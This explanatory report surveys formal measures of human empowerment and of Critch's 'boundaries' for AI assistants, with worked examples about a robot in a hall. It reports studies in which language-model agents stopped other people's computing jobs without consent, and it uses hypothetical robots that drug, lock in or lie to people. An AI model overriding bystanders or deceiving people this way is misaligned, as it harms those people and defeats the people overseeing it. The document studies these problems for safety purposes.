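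An AI should also sometimes decline to help the other party. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent making phone calls for someone, for example to negotiate a bill, should protect its client's private information and hold the client's position under pressure, rather than try to help whoever it is talking to. The company's representative would have more options if the agent revealed the most its client would pay, but withholding this doesn't take anything away from the representative, whereas lying to them or tying up their phone line would. The published rates combine interference and neglect, so they don't show how often assistants made bystanders worse off than if they had done nothing.

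The measure can also miss most of the harm when the assistant stands on a person's goal. A person in the centre of an empty 5×5 grid can reach 21 squares within three steps if they can also stay put. If the assistant occupies one of the furthest squares, the person's standard empowerment falls only from 4.39 to 4.32 bits, but they lose their whole reward if that square was their goal. Because the measure uses only the person's position after three steps, it also can't represent goals that depend on the path they take. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the examples of never entering a room and of eating an apple after finishing a coffee.

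### Adding the bystander's empowerment

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment:

assistant's objective = user's empowerment + bystander's empowerment

They tested it on the 106 hallway layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. (The appendix to the first version lists 51 layouts with a gain and 55 without, which would make the figure 48%.) Where the bystander gained, their empowerment ended up only about 2% higher than with a random assistant.

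Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower with joint empowerment than with an assistant devoted to the user, and the bystander's was significantly higher. In the original hallway layout, though, both people still had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant. The researchers had expected joint empowerment to be less effective at protecting bystanders. An earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), described extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another, but it didn't mention a loss to the user.

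Whether the user's lower reward is a defect depends on what the assistant is for. Yang and colleagues first saw it as a reason to doubt that joint empowerment is an effective way to assist someone. Their revision adds that an assistant may be better aligned with society's values if it accepts a lower reward for its user to preserve a bystander's agency. Someone who buys a wheelchair robot might reasonably want it to put them first, but few people would say it should therefore be free to block a corridor.

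A sum also lets the assistant take away the bystander's only bit whenever this gives the user more than 1 bit. The formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes such trades harder, and a designer could also set a separate minimum for each person. Yang and colleagues tested only the plain sum with equal weights. They also point out that the assistant needs to know what each bystander can do. That may be realistic for one family member but not for everyone in a hospital corridor.

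They credit joint empowerment to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but the original formula is different. It treats the group as one agent and measures how much information its combined actions carry into the next state. Suppose two people each have a switch for the same lamp, and flipping either one turns it on or off. Each person has 1 bit of empowerment if the other leaves their switch alone, so the sum is 2 bits. The original formula gives 1 bit, because the lamp has only two states.

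This version would protect a bystander even less. If the user and a bystander each control one lamp, the group has 2 bits of empowerment, and it still has 2 bits if the AI gives both switches to the user. This wasn't a problem for Van der Heiden and colleagues, who were training teams of artificial agents that shared a reward.

### What the grids leave untested

The random layouts are a skewed sample of situations. The program that generates them always puts boxes around the user, so the assistant has an easy way to increase the user's empowerment. The program places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path to their goal. Bystanders therefore tend to start with more freedom than the user and have more to lose. The rates might be quite different if both people started with the same freedom, or if the bystander were the one behind the boxes. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment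 can occur even if the user doesn't start out trapped, but only if there is a bottleneck.

A 5×5 grid makes bottlenecks likely. Three agents and several boxes share at most 25 squares, so it is hard to move anything without putting it in someone's way. A warehouse robot would usually have somewhere harmless to put a box. But a larger grid would make the three-step horizon a bigger limitation, because an assistant could seal off the far end of a building without affecting anyone's measured empowerment until they came within three steps of the blockage.

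The simulated people are also very passive. In the revised study, they follow a standard path-planning algorithm towards their goals and can't move boxes, ask the assistant to stop, help each other or learn to stay out of its way. A real bystander would probably shout as soon as a robot blocked the corridor, and a decent user would tell it to move the box. This passivity probably makes the experiments exaggerate the problem. But people who adapt can also hide the problem. If staff stop using a corridor because a robot keeps blocking it, they have lost an option even though nobody complains any more.

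Yang and colleagues suggest that limiting an AI's side effects may work only by limiting how much it can help. They point out that the assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less. This is weak evidence about impact measures, because that assistant had no penalty for side effects and the restriction removed the one action that could have undone the harm. Nobody seems to have tested relative reachability, attainable utility preservation or considerate reinforcement learning in these grids.

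### When everyone has their own agent

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication either, but researchers have found related problems with language models. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups in which each person has their own AI agent and the agents share a resource, so everyone is a bystander to everyone else's agent. It compared these groups with a single coordinator serving the whole group.

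In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max stopped or scaled down other people's jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, and its judgments were not checked against human ones. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work in total than other runs of the same scenario, so a score for the whole group would have favoured the agents that overrode people.

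In another test, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone with a routine appointment. The researchers counted a case as a success only if the urgent patient had an appointment by their deadline and the displaced patient got a new one. A gain for the first patient therefore couldn't make up for a loss to the second, as it could in a score that summed their outcomes.

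Serving everyone through one AI doesn't remove the need for such rules. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, model a shared assistant as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, subject to strict rules about whose instructions take priority and who may see which information. The sum leaves out non-users, so only the rules could protect them. Non-users can also become involved without knowing it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed around one user. The problems they describe include assistants inferring sensitive facts about non-users and mistaking a third person's speech for the user's, which a measure of where people can walk would miss.

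Much of the harm in *Worse Together* came from inattention. In a third test, agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that an agent couldn't check out until it had read all its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% in reruns without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. An agent can follow this rule without estimating what other people can do, but the rule only helps people who know about the decision in time to send a message.

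## How is a boundary defined formally?

Measures of people's options start from what a person can do to the world. Formal definitions of a boundary also cover what the world does to the person, and by which route. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, worked out the most detailed one for use in AI safety. He defines a living system by four properties:

- It is a part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside from everything else.
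- Some features of the boundary carry influence in, and others carry it out.
- The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep all four properties going.

The last property is circular on purpose. Systems that keep themselves going last longer, so they are the ones we mostly find around us.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch splits the complete state of the world into four parts, which change from one time step to the next.

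| Part | Symbol | For the person in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | E | The doors, the boxes, the robot, the coffee |
| Perception | P | Light on their retinas, pressure on their fingertips |
| Action | A | The movements of their muscles |
| Inside | V (for "viscera") | Their brain, blood and other organs |

Each detail of the world belongs to exactly one of the four parts. A feature of the boundary belongs to P if the environment mostly controls it and to A if the inside mostly controls it. Scott Garrabrant, who works on related theory, objected that some features seem to be controlled by both sides or neither. Skin temperature might be one example. Critch suggested settling such cases with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors, but Garrabrant thought that forcing a split was too approximate.

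If the boundary is perfect, each side depends on the other only through perception and action:

the next V and A depend only on the present V, A and P

the next P and E depend only on the present A, P and E

The environment therefore needs two steps to affect the person's inside. When a door swings shut, the sight of it first reaches their eyes and then their brain. Infiltration and exfiltration measure how far a real system departs from this pattern. With a prime for the next time step, they are:

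infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

I is mutual information, and the vertical bar means "once you know". So infiltration is the number of extra bits you learn from the environment about the person's next inside state and actions, once you know their present inside state, actions and perception.

Suppose the robot flips a coin to decide whether to slip a tasteless sedative into the person's coffee. Just before they swallow, their body, movements and senses are the same either way. Just afterwards, their body either contains the sedative or doesn't, and you could have predicted which only from the contents of the cup, so the infiltration is 1 bit. What the person sees of the cup adds nothing to the infiltration, because it is already part of P.

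Suppose the person has silently chosen one of four equally likely options. If a brain scanner records the choice before they move, exfiltration is 2 bits. If the robot learns the choice by watching them walk, exfiltration is 0, because the information came out through their actions.

When both quantities are zero, perception and action form a Markov blanket, which means that once you know their values, you can learn nothing more about one side by observing the other. Critch calls the boundary of a living system an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is "directed" because influence enters and leaves through separate channels. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use a nearly identical four-way split, but they assume that living things minimise surprise. Critch thinks this assumption is a mistake, partly because many organisms settle for what is good enough.

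Both formulas describe a single step, and Critch leaves open whether to combine steps by averaging, discounting or taking the maximum. If a drugged cup of coffee causes a one-bit leak in one step, it adds a millionth of a bit to the average over a day of a million steps. Taking the maximum would count the full bit, unless something else, such as a cold virus, caused a bigger leak that day.

The length of a time step matters too. Light from a door can reach the person's eyes and change their brain within a second, so with one-second steps, ordinary seeing would count as infiltration. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, calls the single clock in Critch's definition clearly inadequate. He would prefer to record only which events can influence which others.

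### The decision rule and consent

Critch describes a living system's decisions with a rule that predicts its next inside state and actions:

decision rule: (V, A, P) → probabilities for (V′, A′)

The decisions don't have to be good, since the rule only has to predict what the system does. The rule leaves out the environment, so its predictions can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero.

One way to measure the rule's error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. On this measure, the smallest error any rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration. In the coffee example, the best rule gives even odds that the sedative will enter the person's body, so either outcome carries 1 bit of surprise, compared with none for someone who knew what was in the cup.

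A rule keeps fitting someone only if infiltration stays low and their own choices don't destroy the system the rule describes. Critch's fourth property amounts to the second condition.

Critch also uses the rule to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia (single-celled organisms) exchange DNA, each opens its boundary to the other. He doesn't count this as a violation if each paramecium opened its boundary because of its own rule, and the other didn't interfere with that rule.

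The infiltration formula can't make this distinction. Suppose a person joins a drug trial in which a coin flip decides whether they get a sedative or an identical-looking placebo. They agreed to this, but the infiltration is still 1 bit, the same as in the robot coffee example. An AI would have to check consent separately, by working out whether the person's own rule led to the crossing.

That can be difficult even for a cell. Cells let in some viruses through the same machinery that takes in useful molecules, so the cell's own rule arguably opened the boundary in both cases. The virus soon ends that rule, but this doesn't by itself show that it violated the boundary, since an operation can also kill a patient who understood the risk and chose to have it.

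Davidad gives the example of a patient who wants a surgeon to remove a tumour. An AI that protected boundaries too strictly would stop the blade from entering the skin. He would like a set of "boundary protocols" for when one agent may cross another's boundary, an idea he attributes to Critch, but he doesn't yet see how to write them mathematically.

### A hospitable environment

A matching rule describes how the world responds to the living system:

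situation rule: (A, P, E) → probabilities for (P′, E′)

This rule can be exact only if exfiltration is zero. It continues to fit only if the environment is also "sufficiently hospitable", meaning that the environment doesn't destroy the conditions under which the rule applies. Critch suggests that this could define having a niche. A living system survives only if neither rule leads to events that badly undermine either rule.

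This brings some of a person's options into the definition of a boundary. If the robot locks the person in the hall for a month without food, the person dies, and neither rule describes them any longer. The environment was inhospitable even though nothing crossed their skin.

But if the robot locks them in for an afternoon, both rules can still fit. The state of the locks is part of E, so the situation rule correctly predicts that the doors won't open. The decision rule predicts that the person will try the handles and then sit down. Critch's definition therefore protects the options someone needs to survive as a decision-maker, but not every option they would like. He also doesn't say how much error is too much, so the definition gives no exact point at which a poor environment becomes inhospitable.

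### When impact is too much

In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch (2022) applies the definition to several problems in AI safety, including impact regularisation, which uses an impact measure as a penalty. He discusses it together with the problem of getting an AI to stop once it has done enough. He suggests that for many tasks, "enough" means enough to keep some living or life-supporting system going, such as enough food for a person or enough repairs to keep a highway safe. He says "too much" will often mean violating such a system's boundaries, for example by encroaching on a person's autonomy, privacy or freedom, moving money between companies without permission, or destroying a beautiful park to build a road.

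On this view, the size of a change matters less than how it comes about. Critch compares a well-behaved AI to an electrician, who may affect your home through repairs you have agreed to but may not sneak in and unplug your heater, even to prevent an electrical problem. Relative reachability would barely penalise the unplugging, because anyone can plug the heater back in. Critch considers it a violation because you did not agree to it. He wants AI systems to have both a goal and a scope that limits the means they may use, and even what they may think about, while pursuing the goal.

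He states that his boundaries can express autonomy, privacy and freedom, but he doesn't show how for each one. Privacy corresponds fairly well to low exfiltration, and one part of autonomy to low infiltration. Freedom is harder to express this way, because a locked door can restrict a person without putting anything into their body or taking anything out of their head. The requirement of a hospitable environment covers only extreme cases.

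Critch deliberately avoids basing his account on people's preference for having their boundaries respected. He treats boundaries as more basic than preferences because different observers can often confirm a boundary by counting bits of mutual information, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour. For the same reason, he expects boundaries to play a special role in bargaining. He conjectures that groups of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries because they can all recognise them. He calls this speculation but thinks someone could prove a theorem about it.

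Preferences are also an unreliable basis if an AI can change them. An AI that aims only to satisfy people's preferences could give them preferences that are easy to satisfy. Critch regards letting someone change your preferences as a way of opening your boundary to them.

His argument works best for adult bodies. Readers of his and davidad's posts asked when a baby growing inside its mother gets a boundary of its own, and how much alcohol you can serve someone before it becomes a violation. Counting bits doesn't seem to settle either question. Property lines and city limits depend on local law and custom, and a fence one metre to the left might separate the flows of information just as well. Even for an adult, calculating infiltration exactly would require knowing the complete state of the person's inside, which no outside observer does.

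### Davidad's definition: making a model of a person fail

Davidad credits Critch with the mathematics of boundaries but describes a violation differently. He starts with two models of the world, a detailed physical one and an abstract causal one that contains people, their perceptions and their actions. An AI violates a person's boundary if it makes the abstract model's predictions worse than they would otherwise be.

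Some things are hard to predict for everyone, so he measures the error against the best model that has the same variables but allows any influence to cross the boundary. In symbols:

excess error = error of the abstract model − error of the best model with extra influences

The AI pierces the boundary if the excess error is higher than it would have been without the AI's action. Like many impact measures, this definition compares the AI's behavior with a reference policy.

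The hall example shows how this covers more than infiltration. Suppose the abstract model assumes people can walk where they choose, and gives someone who steps towards the kitchen a 99% chance of getting there. The robot then locks every door. The person tries the kitchen door, feels that it is locked and stays in the hall. Infiltration is 0, because they learned about the lock through their hands. But the abstract model gave this outcome a probability of only 1%, so the surprise is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the doors had been open and the person had reached the kitchen, it would have been about 0.01 bits. A model that let the lock affect where a step takes the person would have predicted the outcome correctly, so nearly all of the 6.6 bits is excess error.

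Davidad's definition includes the lock because his abstract model covers how a person's actions normally affect their surroundings, as well as how the surroundings affect the person. The drawback is that someone has to decide what is normal. If a designer built the model from data on people who live behind locked doors, the same lock would add no error.

### Following a person who moves

Scott Garrabrant's complaint about perception and action concerned where to divide the boundary. Sam Eisenstat raised the more basic objection that a Markov blanket can't follow an agent that moves. Abram Demski published this objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023).

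A Markov blanket is usually a set of nodes in a causal graph, and in a physical model each node might stand for one small region of space at one moment. A person in a hall may go to the kitchen or the office, depending on what they hear. A blanket drawn around both routes contains a lot of empty air, while one drawn around only the regions where the person is certain to be stops containing them as soon as they move. Watching which way they go doesn't help, because a blanket is defined over the whole model, including the routes they don't take. You could give the person a node of their own, but then you would already have identified them without the blanket.

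John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that a blanket can consist of any variables that you can calculate from the state of the world, rather than having to be a fixed set of nodes. One such variable is the temperature of the person's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying that the argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption.

Critch's definition allows for such variables, since he derives V, A, P and E from the complete state of the world. But Demski worries that such variables may have no clear place in the underlying causal graph. Without one, it is hard to say which are inputs and which are outputs, and Critch needs that distinction to separate perception from action. One commenter suggested building a higher-level causal model in which every intervention matches a set of physical interventions. This would restore the distinction,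 but somebody would still have to choose the model.

### Which histories to count

Infiltration also depends on how likely each possible history of the world is. If the robot drugs the coffee half the time, infiltration is 1 bit. If it does so 1% of the time, infiltration is about 0.08 bits. If it drugs every cup, infiltration is 0, because the contents of the cup never vary and so carry no information. A robot that always sedates people would therefore score better than one that does so occasionally.

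The opposite error is also possible. In a simulated world that contains only one pattern moving through empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world would show almost no infiltration, because nothing happens that would test them.

A natural reply is to define infiltration by intervention. You compare what would happen to the person if the cup were drugged and if it weren't, giving both cases equal weight. The infiltration is then 1 bit, however often the robot actually drugs the cup. This definition requires a causal model and a choice of which interventions to consider, because a person's skin would hardly count as a boundary if they included shooting the person.

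Davidad's definition doesn't need this change to handle the robot that drugs every cup. The abstract model predicts that people will stay awake after a cup of coffee, and this prediction fails every time because the model doesn't adapt to the robot's behaviour. The best decision rule in Critch's framework, by contrast, would come to predict that people fall asleep.

### Finding boundaries in data

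Critch and davidad both assume that someone can locate the boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for Markov blankets that move. At every moment, it labels each observed element as environment, boundary or inside. An element can't go from inside to environment without first becoming part of the boundary. A few hidden variables summarise each of the three parts, and the algorithm allows no direct influence between the environment and the inside.

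In a simulation of a burning fuse, the algorithm identified the flame as an object and its front and back edges as the boundary, even as the flame moved along the fuse and burned new material. So a Markov blanket can follow something that moves. Critics of Markov blankets had considered this kind of boundary impossible to model.

The results were less clear for Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that knock against each other. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment. In another common solution, it labelled a moving ball on one side as the object, a moving ball on the other side as the environment, and the resting balls between them as the boundary. Both answers are reasonable. Beck and Ramstead explain that any system contains a huge number of blankets, so having a blanket isn't enough to make something an object. Their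 algorithm therefore also favours simple overall descriptions.

But a simple description needn't single out what matters morally. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* treats flames and cells alike, and *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, points out that the algorithm gives no guidance about what a blanket should mean or do. Beck and Ramstead also say that the current version of their algorithm can't be relied on for prediction, because it assumes that the hidden variables change linearly. Davidad's definition would need a model that predicts well.

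In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) describes a program that groups variables sharing a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. When he tried it on simple simulated agents, it soon merged any that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sun.

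Zarncke found this reasonable, since such agents aren't independent of each other. However, an AI that used the program to decide whom to protect might draw a single boundary around two people who run a household together, and then miss anything one did to the other. The program also tends to misclassify variables that rarely change, and it needs data on what happens inside each agent, which Zarncke notes we can't get for people.

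*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) applies the idea to artificial agents. It defines a "boundaried Markov process" for agents that are part of a larger computation, and compares it to a Markov blanket. Infiltration would be easier to calculate for such a program than for a person, because a researcher can read the program's entire internal state and rerun it in a different environment. Nobody seems to have trained an AI to keep infiltration low, even in a gridworld.

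## Do the formulas for options and for boundaries measure the same thing?

No. Empowerment and infiltration both count information that crosses the line between a person and the world, but in opposite directions, and an AI can change either without changing the other. With a prime for the next time step, the formulas are:

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

empowerment = the maximum, over all distributions p(A), of I(A; S′)

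As before, E is the environment, P is the person's perception, A is their movements, and V is their inside. S′ is the resulting state, which here is the room the person is in.

| | Infiltration | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information starts | The environment | The person's movements |
| Where it arrives | Their inside and next movements | The state of the world afterwards |
| What doesn't count | Anything they have already perceived | Nothing |
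| Probabilities used | Those of what really happens | Whichever give the highest result |

Klyubin's group and Critch developed these formulas for different purposes, and nobody seems to have published a comparison. This report's comparison relies on published definitions, but nobody else has checked it.

### Five cases in the hall

Suppose the person makes one move, either staying put or going through one of the three doors. We ignore discounting. We also ignore small leaks such as heat and germs, so unless the robot interferes, the person's next movement depends only on their inside and their senses.

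If the robot leaves everything alone, the person's four moves lead to four different places, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once you know the person's internal state, movements and perception, also knowing the environment doesn't help you predict what they will do next, so infiltration is 0.

Now the robot locks the kitchen and office doors. Three of the person's moves leave them in the hall and one takes them to the street, so empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Infiltration is still 0, because the person learns about the locks by trying the handles. It would be 0 even if the robot had tossed a coin to decide which doors to lock.

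In the third case, the doors are unlocked, but the robot has strapped a device to the person that controls their leg muscles. The device has already flipped a fair coin. Heads sends the person to the kitchen and tails to the street, whatever they have decided. Without seeing the coin, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about their next movement, and after seeing it you have none, so infiltration is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. But empowerment is still 2 bits, because each of the four movements would still lead to a different place and the formula doesn't depend on what picks the movement.

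The robot could also open four new rooms off the hall while the person is wearing the device. There are then eight places to go, so empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The coin still decides between the kitchen and the street, so infiltration is still 1 bit. The person has no say in where they go, yet their empowerment is higher than when the robot left them alone.

Finally, suppose there is no device and every door is unlocked, but the robot tells the person that the kitchen and office doors are locked. Each movement would still lead to a different place, so empowerment is 2 bits. The words came in through the person's ears, so infiltration is 0. But goal-based power changes, because it depends on what the person would actually do. The person believes the robot and wouldn't try either door even if they wanted the kitchen or the office, so the only goals they can attain are staying put and reaching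 the street. Their power falls from 2 bits to log₂(1² + 1² + 0² + 0²) = 1 bit.

| What the robot does | Empowerment | Infiltration | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Locks two doors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attaches the device | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Attaches the device and opens four rooms | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Lies about two doors | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The −1 assumes a reliability parameter ζ of 2. The device gives the person a 1/2 chance of ending up in the kitchen and a 1/2 chance of ending up in the street, whatever they want, and log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1.

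The result for the lie depends on how much the person trusts the robot. If someone who wants the kitchen or the office still tries the door half the time, their goal-based power is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that goal-based power is at least as high as empowerment in a simple one-choice model where ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational. They note that this can fail for people who aren't fully rational, and it fails here because the person acts on a false belief.

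### Why neither number determines the other

Locking doors lowers empowerment without affecting infiltration, and attaching the device raises infiltration without affecting empowerment. You therefore can't calculate either number from the other.

The same is true outside the hall example. The next time step has two parts, which are how the person's inside and movements change and how their surroundings and perception change. Infiltration depends only on the first part, for given probabilities of the present state, while one-move empowerment depends only on the second. A robot can interfere with either part without changing the other.

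Over several moves, the two parts affect each other. A drug that enters the person's blood now may weaken their legs later, so the same attempt to walk doesn't get them as far.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) contains a similar proof about knowledge and control. An agent that observes a hidden quantity directly, but whose actions have no effect, knows everything about the quantity but has no empowerment. Conversely, an agent that can set m unrelated bits but never observes the quantity has m bits of empowerment and no information about the quantity. The proof concerns what an agent can learn by observing, so it doesn't cover infiltration.

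The infiltration figures also depend on timing. If the coin in the device landed during the step in which the person moves, rather than before it, the earlier environment would contain no trace of the result, and infiltration would be 0. Shorter time steps would solve this. If the steps were long enough for the person to hear and believe the lie within one of them, the lie would count as infiltration too.

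### Who picks the movement?

The device doesn't affect empowerment because the formula covers every way the person might choose among the four movements. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) call this the free choice assumption in *Active Inference*. One of them, Daniel Polani, helped invent empowerment. The assumption makes sense if the aim is to rate a situation.

Using the person's real behaviour, as effective empowerment does, doesn't fix this. Suppose the person would always have gone to the kitchen. Their movements never varied, so their effective empowerment over one move was 0. With the device, the robot controls their legs and sends them to the kitchen half the time and to the street the other half. Their movements now carry 1 bit of information about where they end up, so their effective empowerment has risen to 1 bit.

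Wilson and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and actual empowerment with a footballer in front of an open goal. The player could send the ball almost anywhere but will certainly shoot, so their potential empowerment is high and their actual empowerment is low. Ideally, Wilson and colleagues would measure what an agent can really do, but say they have no workable definition of this.

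A formula from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divides empowerment into unused capacity, influence unrelated to the person's goal, and information about the goal. When the person is wearing the device, 1 of the 2 bits of empowerment is the coin's influence, which is unrelated to the goal. The other bit is unused, so no information about the goal gets through. The division would be the same if the person chose between the kitchen and the street by tossing a coin in their head, but infiltration would then be 0. So infiltration can show whether the randomness came from outside the person.

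Both measures miss one kind of control. If the device always sends the person to the kitchen, infiltration is 0, as it was for the robot that drugs every cup. Empowerment is still 2 bits, so both numbers are the same as for someone the robot has left alone.

A designer could fix this by taking a maximum in the infiltration formula too, over everything the environment might do. If the device can send the person to any of the four places, this gives 2 bits even if it always sends them to the kitchen. However, the new formula would measure what could get in rather than what does, so it would also give a positive number for any robot that can drug the coffee, including one that never does.

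### Counting from inside the person

Some of the disagreement comes from what the empowerment formula counts as an action. In *Empowerment*, the channel runs from an agent's actuators to its later sensor readings, and a person's actuators are their muscles. Suppose the robot gives the person a drug that blocks the nerves to their legs. If an action is a leg movement, each movement would still lead to a different place, so empowerment is still 2 bits. But if an action is a decision in the brain, the person stays in the hall whichever of the four decisions they make, so empowerment is 0.

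Goal revelation starts further back, with the person's goal, and measures how much an observer could learn about it from what happens. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of the four places, and the observer sees only where they end up. With two doors locked, someone who wants to stay, or who wants the kitchen or the office, ends up in the hall. The observer sees them in the hall with probability 3/4 and in the street with probability 1/4, so the destination provides about 0.81 bits of information about the goal. The lie has the same effect. With the device, the destination reveals nothing about the goal.

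| Where the count starts | No interference | Two doors locked | Device | Device and four rooms | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Decisions | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Goals | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

A count that starts from decisions falls to 0 when the robot attaches the device, but doesn't fall when the robot lies, because a decision to go to the kitchen would still succeed. A count that starts from goals falls in both cases, because the lie affects which decision the goal leads to. But to compute this count, an AI needs a model of how people's goals affect their behaviour.

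Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a way to tell where the information about the goal was lost. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviour may lead to the same outcome. Locking two doors loses 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits, and so does lying about them. If the person doesn't know about the locks, they try the door they want, so their behaviour still depends on their goal. All 1.19 bits are lost after they act, because different attempts end in the same place. After the lie, they stay put whether they want the kitchen, the office or the hall, so all 1.19 bits are lost before they act.

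This nearly distinguishes interference with the world from interference with the person, but it can't distinguish lies from honest information. If the two doors really are locked and the robot says so, the person also stays put, and the 1.19 bits are again lost before the person acts.

Like empowerment, goal revelation can't detect rewired buttons. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals, each of which the user attains 90% of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, and it stays there if somebody swaps the connections so that the user never succeeds. Infiltration wouldn't change either, since nothing has bypassed the user's senses.

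Starting from the inside does produce a direct link to infiltration. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, were looking for a way to find individuals, such as organisms or colonies, in data. They split what determines a system's next state, S′, into two parts:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

Here S is the system's present state. They call I(S′; S) autonomy, and I(S′; E | S) measures how far the system is from being closed to its environment. The second quantity resembles infiltration, but seeing something unexpected would also raise it if the system includes the person's senses.

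We can apply the same split to the person's decision and next movement. Suppose the person is equally likely to make any of the four decisions, and a new device tosses two coins to pick one of the four movements.

| How often the device takes over | From the person's decision | From the device | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half the time, at random | 0.45 | 1.55 | 2 |
| Always | 0 | 2 | 2 |

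In the middle row, the person makes the movement they decided on 5/8 of the time, because the device sometimes picks it by chance. All four movements are equally likely, and the decision and the device together determine which one happens, so the total is always 2 bits and each bit from the device means one fewer from the person. With the earlier one-coin device, only two movements are possible, so the person loses 2 bits but infiltration rises by only 1.

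Krakauer and colleagues also consider defining autonomy as I(S′; S | E), which assumes you know the state of the environment. With this version, the link can disappear. Suppose the person chooses between two doors, and a device reverses their choice if its coin lands heads. Once you know how the coin landed, you can predict exactly where they will go from their decision, so this version gives 1 bit, as if there were no device. But the person doesn't know how the coin landed, so they can't control which door they go through, and the original version gives 0.

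### Requiring a hospitable environment

Another way to bring the measures together is to add Critch's requirement, from *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, that the environment be hospitable. This protects the options a person needs to survive, regardless of how much they add to empowerment. Suppose the only food is in the kitchen, and the robot locks one door for a month. Locking either the kitchen or the office reduces the person's empowerment from 2 bits to 1.58, but only locking the kitchen would starve them.

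If the robot locked all three doors but passed meals through a hatch, it would meet the requirement, even though the person's empowerment over which room they are in would fall to 0.

A stricter standard than preserving empowerment would combine zero infiltration with a rule that the robot may not change how the surroundings respond to the person's movements. The rule would preserve one-move empowerment, which depends only on those responses. But preserving empowerment doesn't guarantee that the responses stay the same, because replacing the kitchen with a broom cupboard changes them and leaves empowerment at 2 bits.

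Critch's rule for the surroundings can't be this condition, because it already takes the locks into account. A designer would need a simpler rule that ignores them, like davidad's abstract model. The stricter condition would also stop the robot from freeing a jammed door or opening the four new rooms, unless the designer made exceptions for improvements. It would still allow the lie, because the lie changes neither the doors nor what bypasses the person's senses.

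### Published links between empowerment and boundaries

Nobody seems to have published a theorem that connects empowerment with infiltration, or with Markov blankets more generally. The closest formal result comes from *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), which defines plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. The definition is the same as that of empowerment, but with information flowing from observations to actions. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) uses the same definition for a single agent in a particular environment.

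However, plasticity isn't infiltration. Information can enter or leave a person through perception and action, or it can bypass them, which gives four flows:

| | Through perception or action | Bypassing them |
|---|---|---|
| Inward | Plasticity | Infiltration |
| Outward | Empowerment | Exfiltration |

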